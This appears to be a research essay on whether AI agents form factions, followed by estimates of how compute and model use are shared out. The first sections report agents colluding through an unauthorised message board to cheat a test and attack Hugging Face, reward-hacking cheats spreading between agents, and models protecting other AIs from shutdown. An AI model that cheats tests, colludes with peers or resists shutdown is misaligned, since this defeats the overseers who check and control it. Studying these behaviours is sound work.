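Another experiment tested whether Claude was responding to the other agent's label or to the model behind it. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51 percent of trials, but to a real copy of Opus labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 percent. The label had a clear effect, while the actual model had no significant effect. Identical weights were evidently not enough to make these copies help each other, and anyone who can forge a label could obtain the same help.

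Even a meaningless group label can change how often a model adopts other participants' wrong answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. The researchers then assigned each model to Group Blue by adding one sentence to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any request. The models followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4 percent of the time and a wrong Green majority only 4.2 percent. When the labels named the models' real families instead, the gap was slightly smaller, 16.4 against 6.9 percent. The differences mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

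Two other papers support this. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) found that agents with assigned personas accepted wrong answers much more often from peers with similar identities. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that mixed groups cooperated less well when members saw one another's family labels. A system prompt is apparently enough to create a mild allegiance, though copying a wrong answer in a quiz is very different from taking sides in a conflict.

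Cooperation between copies can also be misleading evidence of shared goals. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes experiments in which six players contribute to preventing a shared loss. If all six are copies of one model and all contribute, they may be responding to the danger, or each may be following a fixed rule. Other experiments therefore put one model with five scripted players, or mixed two models in the same game. Several models could work out which choice was better as the risk changed, yet kept contributing the same amount. Such a model might cooperate with its copies only because it cooperates with everyone.

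Agents have acted together on a large scale in one real case. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were running in separate sandboxes, environments that isolate software from other systems. The investigators' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. Cassel and colleagues quote its finding that agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers", and note that some risked their own scores to test techniques for the others.

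Agents that cared only about their own success would have had little reason to make such sacrifices. Their motive is unclear, but Cassel and colleagues suggest that they may have cared about their peers or regarded the whole swarm as themselves. The agents also worked for the same company on similar tasks, so the case doesn't show whether copies working for different principals would unite against them. Researchers could test this by having two copies of a model work for rival companies and giving each a chance to betray its employer to help the other copy.

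Models might also side with AIs in general against people. Cassel and colleagues cite experiments by Potter and colleagues in which all eight leading models tested sometimes acted to protect another AI from shutdown. If models also did this in real conflicts, those with different developers and different everyday goals could form one faction when people tried to switch AIs off.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

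Agents can also become more alike after deployment by seeing one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to trick the test and told them to report a task they could not complete.

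When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier programs, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest programs. All of these agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat looks like permission, and that any cheat in the record shows agents a method that works. Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with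 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

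These results make it harder to equate a faction with a model. Copies of one model behaved differently depending on their neighbours, and several different models became more alike. Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open-weight models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, so at least one difference between models remained under the same conditions.

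It is less clear that the agents' goals changed. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. A group of agents can therefore come to pursue the same thing after deployment, but in these experiments the convergence mostly faded without the shared context. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

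The effect might last longer if developers trained new models on the agents' work. Vaid cites research by Betley and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, but it is an open question whether an accepted cheat in a training set would do so. Testing agents separately before deployment may give a different count from testing them after they have worked together.

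### Adjusting the effective number for similarity

Goals can be partly alike, and treating every group as either the same faction or a completely separate one loses that information. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised a measure of biological diversity in which similar species add less diversity than very different ones. It works equally well for factions:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum, across all pairs, of share × share × similarity)

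The shares are fractions that add up to 1. Similarity runs from 0, for groups with nothing in common, to 1, for groups with identical goals. The sum includes each group paired with itself, at a similarity of 1, and counts every other pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose again that four factions hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the compute. Pairing each faction with itself contributes 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the pairs of different factions have a combined weight of 0.70. If the similarity between any two different factions is 0, those pairs contribute nothing and the effective number of factions is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3. If the similarity is 0.5, they contribute 0.35 and the effective number falls to 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5.

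| Similarity between any two factions | Four factions with 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 1,000 equal factions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Similarity has an even larger effect on a long tail. If every pair of factions is equally similar, the effective number of factions cannot exceed 1 divided by that similarity, however many factions there are. For example, a thousand equally sized factions with a pairwise similarity of 0.1 count as fewer than ten.

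The result is only as accurate as the similarities used to calculate it. The similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 that Jiang and colleagues found between models' answers are unsuitable because they compare text, and even answers with different ideas typically score 0.7. Using them would give 1.1 to 1.3 for the four factions, almost a single faction. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues compared are a more suitable input, but they leave out conflicts between models that each put themselves first.

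A more suitable input is how often two groups take the same side when their interests or instructions give them a reason to fight. This rate needs the same correction for chance that Goel and colleagues applied to mistakes. In conflicts with two equally likely sides, unrelated groups would take the same side half the time. Groups that did so in 75 percent of conflicts would therefore have a similarity of (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If they took the same side less often than chance, the analyst would enter 0, since the formula that uses these similarities does not allow negative values.

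Nobody has measured this for a large population of agents, so an estimate has to try a range of values, and it should use different values for different conflicts. Four models that work for rival companies might follow their employers in a dispute over prices, which would give an effective number near 3.3. If the same four all resisted an attempt to shut AIs down, the number for that conflict would be close to 1.

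## Measuring shares of compute

One company can own an AI chip while another uses it. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, and rents all of it to Anthropic, which can use the chips for its own research or to run agents for its customers. An analyst therefore has to measure shares of compute separately for the companies that own chips, those that sell access to them and those that use them. Google has the largest share among owners, Amazon among sellers and, probably, OpenAI among users.

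### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training. How fast a chip runs a model can depend more on how quickly it moves data to and from memory, so two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to run different numbers of agents.

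By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of that computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent, so the share is uncertain by several points, but both estimates show a modest rise. Google alone owned a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

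Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so researchers have to estimate ownership from sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had attributed about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent.

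The next step is to turn revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 percent less than other buyers, so each dollar buys them more. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, they receive more chips per dollar than the average buyer by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d at 10 percent, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

Epoch AI credits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese owners. Google ranks first because its own chips, called TPUs, add 3.7 million H100-equivalents to its total. It accounted for only about 9 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, compared with Microsoft's 21 percent.

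These figures imply that the effective number of owners is at most about 8.7. The HHI would be lowest if the other four hyperscalers had equal shares and countless tiny owners had the remaining 29 percent, which would give 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154. Epoch AI credits each data centre to the technology company that controls it, even though outside investors own part of some data centres and others serve as collateral for loans.

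### Who sells cloud capacity

Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet. In Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, the market research firm Synergy Research Group puts worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. The largest sellers had these shares:

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
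|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% |
| Microsoft | 19% |
| Google | 16% |
| Oracle | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% |
| SpaceX | 3% |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each |
| Twelve others, including OpenAI, Huawei and Tencent | about 1% each |

The HHI from these shares is:

26² + 19² + 16² + 2 × 4² + 3² + 3 × 2² + 12 × 1² = 1,358

The companies in the table have 90 percent of the market. If none of the others has more than 1 percent, they add at most 10 points to the HHI, which is then about 1,360, and the effective number is about 7. American competition authorities would call this moderately concentrated. The market was slightly more concentrated a year earlier, when Amazon had 29 percent, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These three contributed 1,410 points to the index then and 1,293 in 2026.

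The calculation is precise because Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Infrastructure Services* identifies nearly all the sellers, but it measures the market for cloud services rather than for AI compute. It covers rented servers, software platforms and privately hosted clouds, so hosting a shop's website or a hospital's database counts in the same way as renting out a cluster of AI chips. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but is missing from the ranking because it has no cloud division. The same chip can also earn revenue for two companies in the table, for instance when SpaceX charges Anthropic for it and Anthropic charges a customer.

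### Who uses the chips

A ranking of users reflects the number of factions more closely, because it groups compute by the developer whose models run on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million operating H100-equivalents.

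| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

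The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported because the company has published how much electrical power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to get from power to chips:

1. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.
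2. The last figure could be off by 50 megawatts because of rounding. There is also some doubt about what it covers. Epoch AI thinks it is 90 percent likely to mean the computing equipment alone and 10 percent likely to include the rest of the data centre, such as cooling. With these and other adjustments, the median is 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after an installation delay of between half a quarter and two quarters.
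4. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210.
5. Adding up the chips gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

As the fourth step shows, power alone is a poor measure because a company with newer chips can have nearly 1.8 times as much compute for the same electricity.

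OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to that estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000.

The evidence about the other developers is mostly weaker. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a competitor's guess. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

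For Google DeepMind, the main difficulty is that Google uses its chips for many other things. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's models and research use 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other half:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

DeepMind's share is then 46 percent of Google's 3.4 million operating H100-equivalents. The 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesswork, so DeepMind's range is wide. Meta's share is similarly uncertain because the company uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Its AI lab may use as little as a third of Meta's compute or as much as four-fifths. The estimate for SpaceXAI is firmer, since most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres. The documentation's estimate of 635,000 is slightly higher than the announcement's, to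 allow for the chance that part of a new cluster was already running.

Epoch AI also treats two similar arrangements differently. Its estimate for OpenAI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Its estimate for Anthropic includes the chips cloud companies use to run Claude, which are probably about a tenth of Anthropic's total. If an agent's weights determine which side it takes, OpenAI's figure is too low. Excluding Microsoft's chips makes more sense for measuring what OpenAI controls, because OpenAI may be unable to move them to other work.

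Much of this compute does not serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and its own research and training. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Even if every agent is loyal to its principal, an analyst should divide only the compute that serves Anthropic's customers among them, and count Anthropic as the principal for the rest.

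### The unattributed rest

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly concluded that their combined share was probably under half.

The 16 million figure is an estimate that assumes a chip starts work one quarter after its sale. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million would have been in operation, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be 51 percent of the total. But the estimates for Google and Meta also depend on the delay, and lowering them to match reduces the five developers' share to about 47 percent.

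Nobody has a full breakdown of the other 62 percent. Epoch AI suggests the likely users include smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. The effective number of users depends almost entirely on how this 62 percent is divided, because the five developers contribute only about 325 points to the HHI.

| If the other 62% belongs to | HHI | Effective number |
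|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny users | 325 | 31 |
| Ten equal users | 706 | 14 |
| Three equal users | 1,595 | 6.3 |
| One user | 4,133 | 2.4 |

The last row is an arithmetical extreme, because the remainder cannot all belong to one user. It includes Chinese companies, Meta's recommendation systems and many unconnected businesses. The remainder might still contain large factions. If weights determine which side agents take, all businesses that run the same open-weight model belong to the same faction, whoever owns the chips.

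Some of the remaining compute doesn't run agents. Meta's recommendation systems alone may use about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, and these systems don't take sides in a conflict. Counting only the five developers gives an effective number of 4.5, with OpenAI at 28 percent. But leaving out the other chips completely would be a mistake, because Meta could use them to run agents if it had a strong enough reason.

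An effective number of 31 is weak evidence that power is diffuse, because it comes from assuming that the least-known part of the world's compute is also divided into the smallest shares.

### What has changed since the end of 2025

There is no comparable breakdown for a later date, but several newer figures suggest that the shares have changed. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half of the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of it may belong to Anthropic, which planned to buy its own TPUs in 2026.

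OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in compute spending is much smaller than it was in 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July through September 2026, more than the $6.8 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is based on a recent rate and OpenAI's is a plan for the whole year.

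OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. Their share has probably risen since, as Epoch AI expected in May 2026. SpaceX has grown quickly too. By mid-2026 it owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, with about 1.1 million of them available to its own AI lab.

### Tenants and landlords

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Some of the companies that rent chips to others are also tenants themselves.

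| Tenant | Main landlords |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with newer contracts at Google and Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, in addition to its own chips |
| Google | SpaceX, from October 2026, in addition to its own chips |
| Microsoft | CoreWeave and other specialist AI cloud companies, in addition to its own chips |

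This makes cloud share a poor proxy for factions. Treating each cloud company as a faction would split up copies of Claude according to whether they ran in a data center owned by Amazon, Google or SpaceX, and would group OpenAI's agents with Anthropic's whenever they ran in the same company's data centers. Nothing in the experiments on models' goals suggests that an agent sides with the owner of its chips.

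Landlords do have another kind of power, because they can cut off their tenants. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was probably getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents from two Amazon campuses, or roughly 40 to 60 percent of its compute. If Amazon had cut off access, Anthropic would have lost about half its compute at once. Google and SpaceX, two of its other landlords, develop models that compete with Claude.

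Contracts offer only limited protection. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, but this mainly binds Anthropic, not its suppliers. Under its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the compute. It may end an agreement if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic could then stop paying, but it would have to find other chips.

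Compute providers also depend on AI developers. In AIStockWire's tracker, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of all signed AI compute contracts, and all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion comes from OpenAI. A provider that cut off such a customer would lose an enormous amount of business. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including optional maximums, so the true sums may be smaller. Still, a provider seems unlikely to cut off a major developer over an ordinary commercial dispute. It would be more likely to do so in an emergency, such as a developer losing control of its agents.

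Leases can also move compute between developers quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second data centre for $1.25 billion a month. It later agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month. Each deal involved almost half as much compute as SpaceX's lab was using at the end of 2025.

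An estimate therefore needs to include both the compute each developer normally uses and the compute it would keep if its outside providers cut it off. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 7 percent of the world's operating compute and would have kept almost none of it. Google DeepMind would keep nearly all of its compute, as long as Google itself continued to support it.

### The United States, China and other countries

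American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The five hyperscalers had 71 percent at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud company, had about 4 percent and SpaceX's AI division had about 3 percent, bringing the total to 78 percent. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

The remaining 17 percent or so belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. Some are smaller American companies, and others take part in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects to give countries other than the United States their own computing capacity. These projects brought in 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

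China's official share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. Its median estimate for Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is only 400,000. Including the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 6.5 and 13 percent. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ByteDance, for example, rents chips from Oracle, and the ownership figures count them as Oracle's.

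Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Imports could make a bigger difference if the United States allows more of them.

If each government took control of every company based in its country, the effective number of owners would be between 1.1 and 1.6. The lower figure assumes that all the unlisted owners are American, and the higher one that they are spread over many other countries. Both figures count compute by the location of the owner's headquarters, but American hyperscalers have built many data centres abroad. A foreign government could seize the ones on its territory, so the US government might control less compute in a war than American companies own in peacetime.

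The ranking of users has a similar gap, because it doesn't yet include any Chinese developers. Epoch AI (2026) began with American companies because it knew that industry better, though it believes the five it chose had the most compute. Counting only Chinese developers' own chips may also understate their influence, since anyone can run their open-weight models on American hardware.

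## Measuring which models the agents run on

Shares of inference are a better guide to which agents are running now than shares of total compute, because AI developers use much of their compute for training and research. Companies count inference in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. With a few assumptions, these counts give a rough estimate of how many agents are running at once and some idea of which models they use.

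### From tokens to agents

Each agent uses tokens at a limited speed, so:

agents running at once = (all tokens per second × fraction used by agents) ÷ tokens per second per agent

The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Nobody knows what fraction of these tokens agents use. The cloud company Vercel runs an AI gateway that passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. Agents used 59 percent of the tokens on that gateway in spring 2026, after their share doubled in six months.

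For the speed, Epoch AI takes 35 output tokens a second as about the slowest that users find acceptable. An agent reads much more than it writes, because at every step it goes back over its instructions, files and earlier work. A typical request from a coding agent contains about 25,000 tokens of input, and Epoch AI assumes 1,000 tokens of output. An agent that reads 25 tokens for every one it writes uses 35 × 26 = 910 tokens a second, which gives:

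5 billion × 0.59 ÷ 910 ≈ 3.2 million agents

The result depends heavily on how much the agents read:

| Tokens read for each token written | Agents running at once |
|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary requests) | 9.4 million |
| 25 (typical coding agent) | 3.2 million |
| 128 (long coding sessions) | 650,000 |

The 59 percent is probably too high for the whole world, because software developers use Vercel's gateway heavily and worldwide traffic includes many summaries of search results. If agents used only 20 percent of all tokens, the middle estimate would fall to 1.1 million. But the estimate also leaves out agents that are waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply, since they use no tokens while they wait. If agents spend half their time waiting, twice as many are in the middle of a task as estimated.

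Even so, a few million is far below the 33 to 167 million agents that Li and Bye thought chips made through 2027 could run with the most capable models. The figure of a few million is an estimate for early 2026, and use has grown quickly since.

In early 2026, Microsoft projected that more than 250 of its customers would each process over a trillion tokens that year, as the venture capitalist Tunguz reports in *Google earnings Q4 2025*. A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000 a second, which by the same arithmetic is enough to keep only 35 typical coding agents running around the clock.

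### Demand is growing faster than capacity

In Epoch AI's analysis, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla compared how fast token use and the hardware that serves it have grown. They estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers had bought about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute.

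A chip processes all of a request's input at once, at a pace set by the speed of its arithmetic. It then writes the output one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory. Users can share one fetch of the weights, so a rack of chips produces more tokens in total as more people use it, until it reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed. Longer inputs mean it reaches that limit with fewer users. In a simplified calculation, the total output of a rack of 72 GB200 chips stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users if each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but at about 130 if each has 25,000.

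After Emberson and Sevilla had adjusted the calculation to match real tests, they got these capacities:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while worldwide token use was growing about tenfold, judging by totals from Exponential View and Google. Emberson and Sevilla concluded that a shortage of capacity was near, particularly for agents that work through long documents or large programs. In a shortage, prices for the largest models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones. The best-funded organisations would then run a growing share of the most capable agents, even if the total number of agents kept rising.

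It is less clear that the shortage had already begun. In theory, the chips could have served all the world's traffic at the time with a model like Kimi K2.6, if inputs were not too long. But leading models are probably larger, and their developers also need chips for training. Anthropic was already reducing customers' quotas at busy hours.

Google's figures suggest slower growth than tenfold. Google was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, according to its *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025*. By May 2026 it was processing 1.2 billion a second, or about 3.2 quadrillion a month, roughly two and a half times as many. Much of this traffic is unrelated to agents, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort rather than real usage.

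Traffic through Google's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models, is more relevant to agents. It was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was nearly 32 billion a year later, 40 percent more than three months before. Traffic therefore grew about 4.6-fold in a year, which is much closer to the growth of capacity. Capacity may have limited this growth, since customers cannot use tokens that Google lacks the chips to produce. Recorded use is therefore a minimum estimate of demand.

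The fastest reported growth is inside OpenAI. An October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's page *Leading AI companies* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace cannot continue for long. Part of the growth may come from researchers choosing more expensive models, which raises the value of their use without adding agents.

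OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each workday of human labour. That is almost 25 hours, the equivalent of about one agent running around the clock for every researcher on a working day. Before June, agents' total running time was less than humans' total working time.

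OpenAI's business customers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 64 percent of their combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June 2026, according to the company's *Enterprise signals*. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports a share of 99.8 percent within OpenAI itself. Most of the text that models write for these organisations now comes from agents' work rather than chats.

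### How use divides among models

The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a gateway that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In one week of late October 2026, its ten busiest models processed 121 trillion tokens. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 44 percent of those tokens. Models from five Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi) together processed 81 percent, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia processed the rest.

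Vercel's gateway has different customers and shows different results. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts Anthropic first in July 2026, with DeepSeek second.

| Developer | OpenRouter, share of requests, week of 19 October | Vercel, share of tokens, July |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.5% | about 25% |
| Google | 20.1% (probably) | 10.7% |
| OpenAI | 18.5% | 12.8% |
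| Anthropic | 5.5% | 29.8% |
| All others | 29.5% | about 22% |
| Effective number of developers | 6.1 | 4.9–5.6 |

The two columns disagree partly because they measure different things. One long agent task may use as many tokens as a thousand short questions, so a developer whose models do mostly long tasks has a larger share of tokens than of requests. New models can quickly change the gap between the two shares. On Vercel's gateway, requests to Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to an earlier Kimi model.

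Neither gateway is a representative sample of worldwide use. OpenRouter's 121 trillion tokens equal about 4 percent of Exponential View's worldwide total for a week, and that total was already months old. No Google model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, yet Google's own API handled about 320 trillion tokens a week, more than two and a half times the ten models' combined total. A company that has settled on one developer can buy from it directly. Gateways attract customers who want to compare or switch models, so they probably make the population look more varied than it is.

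Price also distorts the ranking. A free version of a MiniMax model was fourth on OpenRouter that week, after its traffic had grown more than tenfold. Over the previous 30 days, the third most used model was "Space Bunny Alpha", whose developer OpenRouter lists only as "stealth". An analyst who groups agents by developer can't attribute its 47 trillion tokens to a known developer. Comparing its mistakes with those of known models, as Kim and colleagues did for other pairs of models, might help to identify it.

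Large American developers lead in surveys of businesses. The investment firm Menlo Ventures attributes 40 percent of businesses' spending on models to Anthropic, 27 percent to OpenAI and 21 percent to Google. These figures, quoted by the blogger kcalhoon, are older than Vercel's. Spending is an imperfect measure of use, because a dollar buys many more tokens from a cheap model. But such surveys can include companies that buy directly from a developer, whose use doesn't appear in the gateways' data.

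### The rise of open-weight models

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 29 percent in June and 36 percent in July. It reached a record 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The share was higher on OpenRouter, where Tunguz found that open-weight models produced 69 percent of the tokens that could be classified as coming from open-weight or closed models.

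The early growth came from relatively few customers. In June, when open-weight models handled 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers was running one in production, according to Constellation Research. Open-weight models probably have a much smaller share worldwide than on either gateway. Google alone handled almost a quarter of the world's tokens in spring 2026, mainly with closed models, and many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies.

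Heavy use of open-weight models doesn't necessarily mean many factions. In July one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway, 70 percent more than any other model. If an agent's weights determine which faction it joins, one faction did all of that work.

Download counts are an unreliable measure of how much people use the open-weight models that they run on their own hardware. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, publishes these counts for each model and fine-tune. But a company can download a file once and run ten thousand instances from it, while an automatic software test may download the same file every night and never use it for real work. The site's lists of fine-tunes are also unreliable because they include versions that nobody runs.

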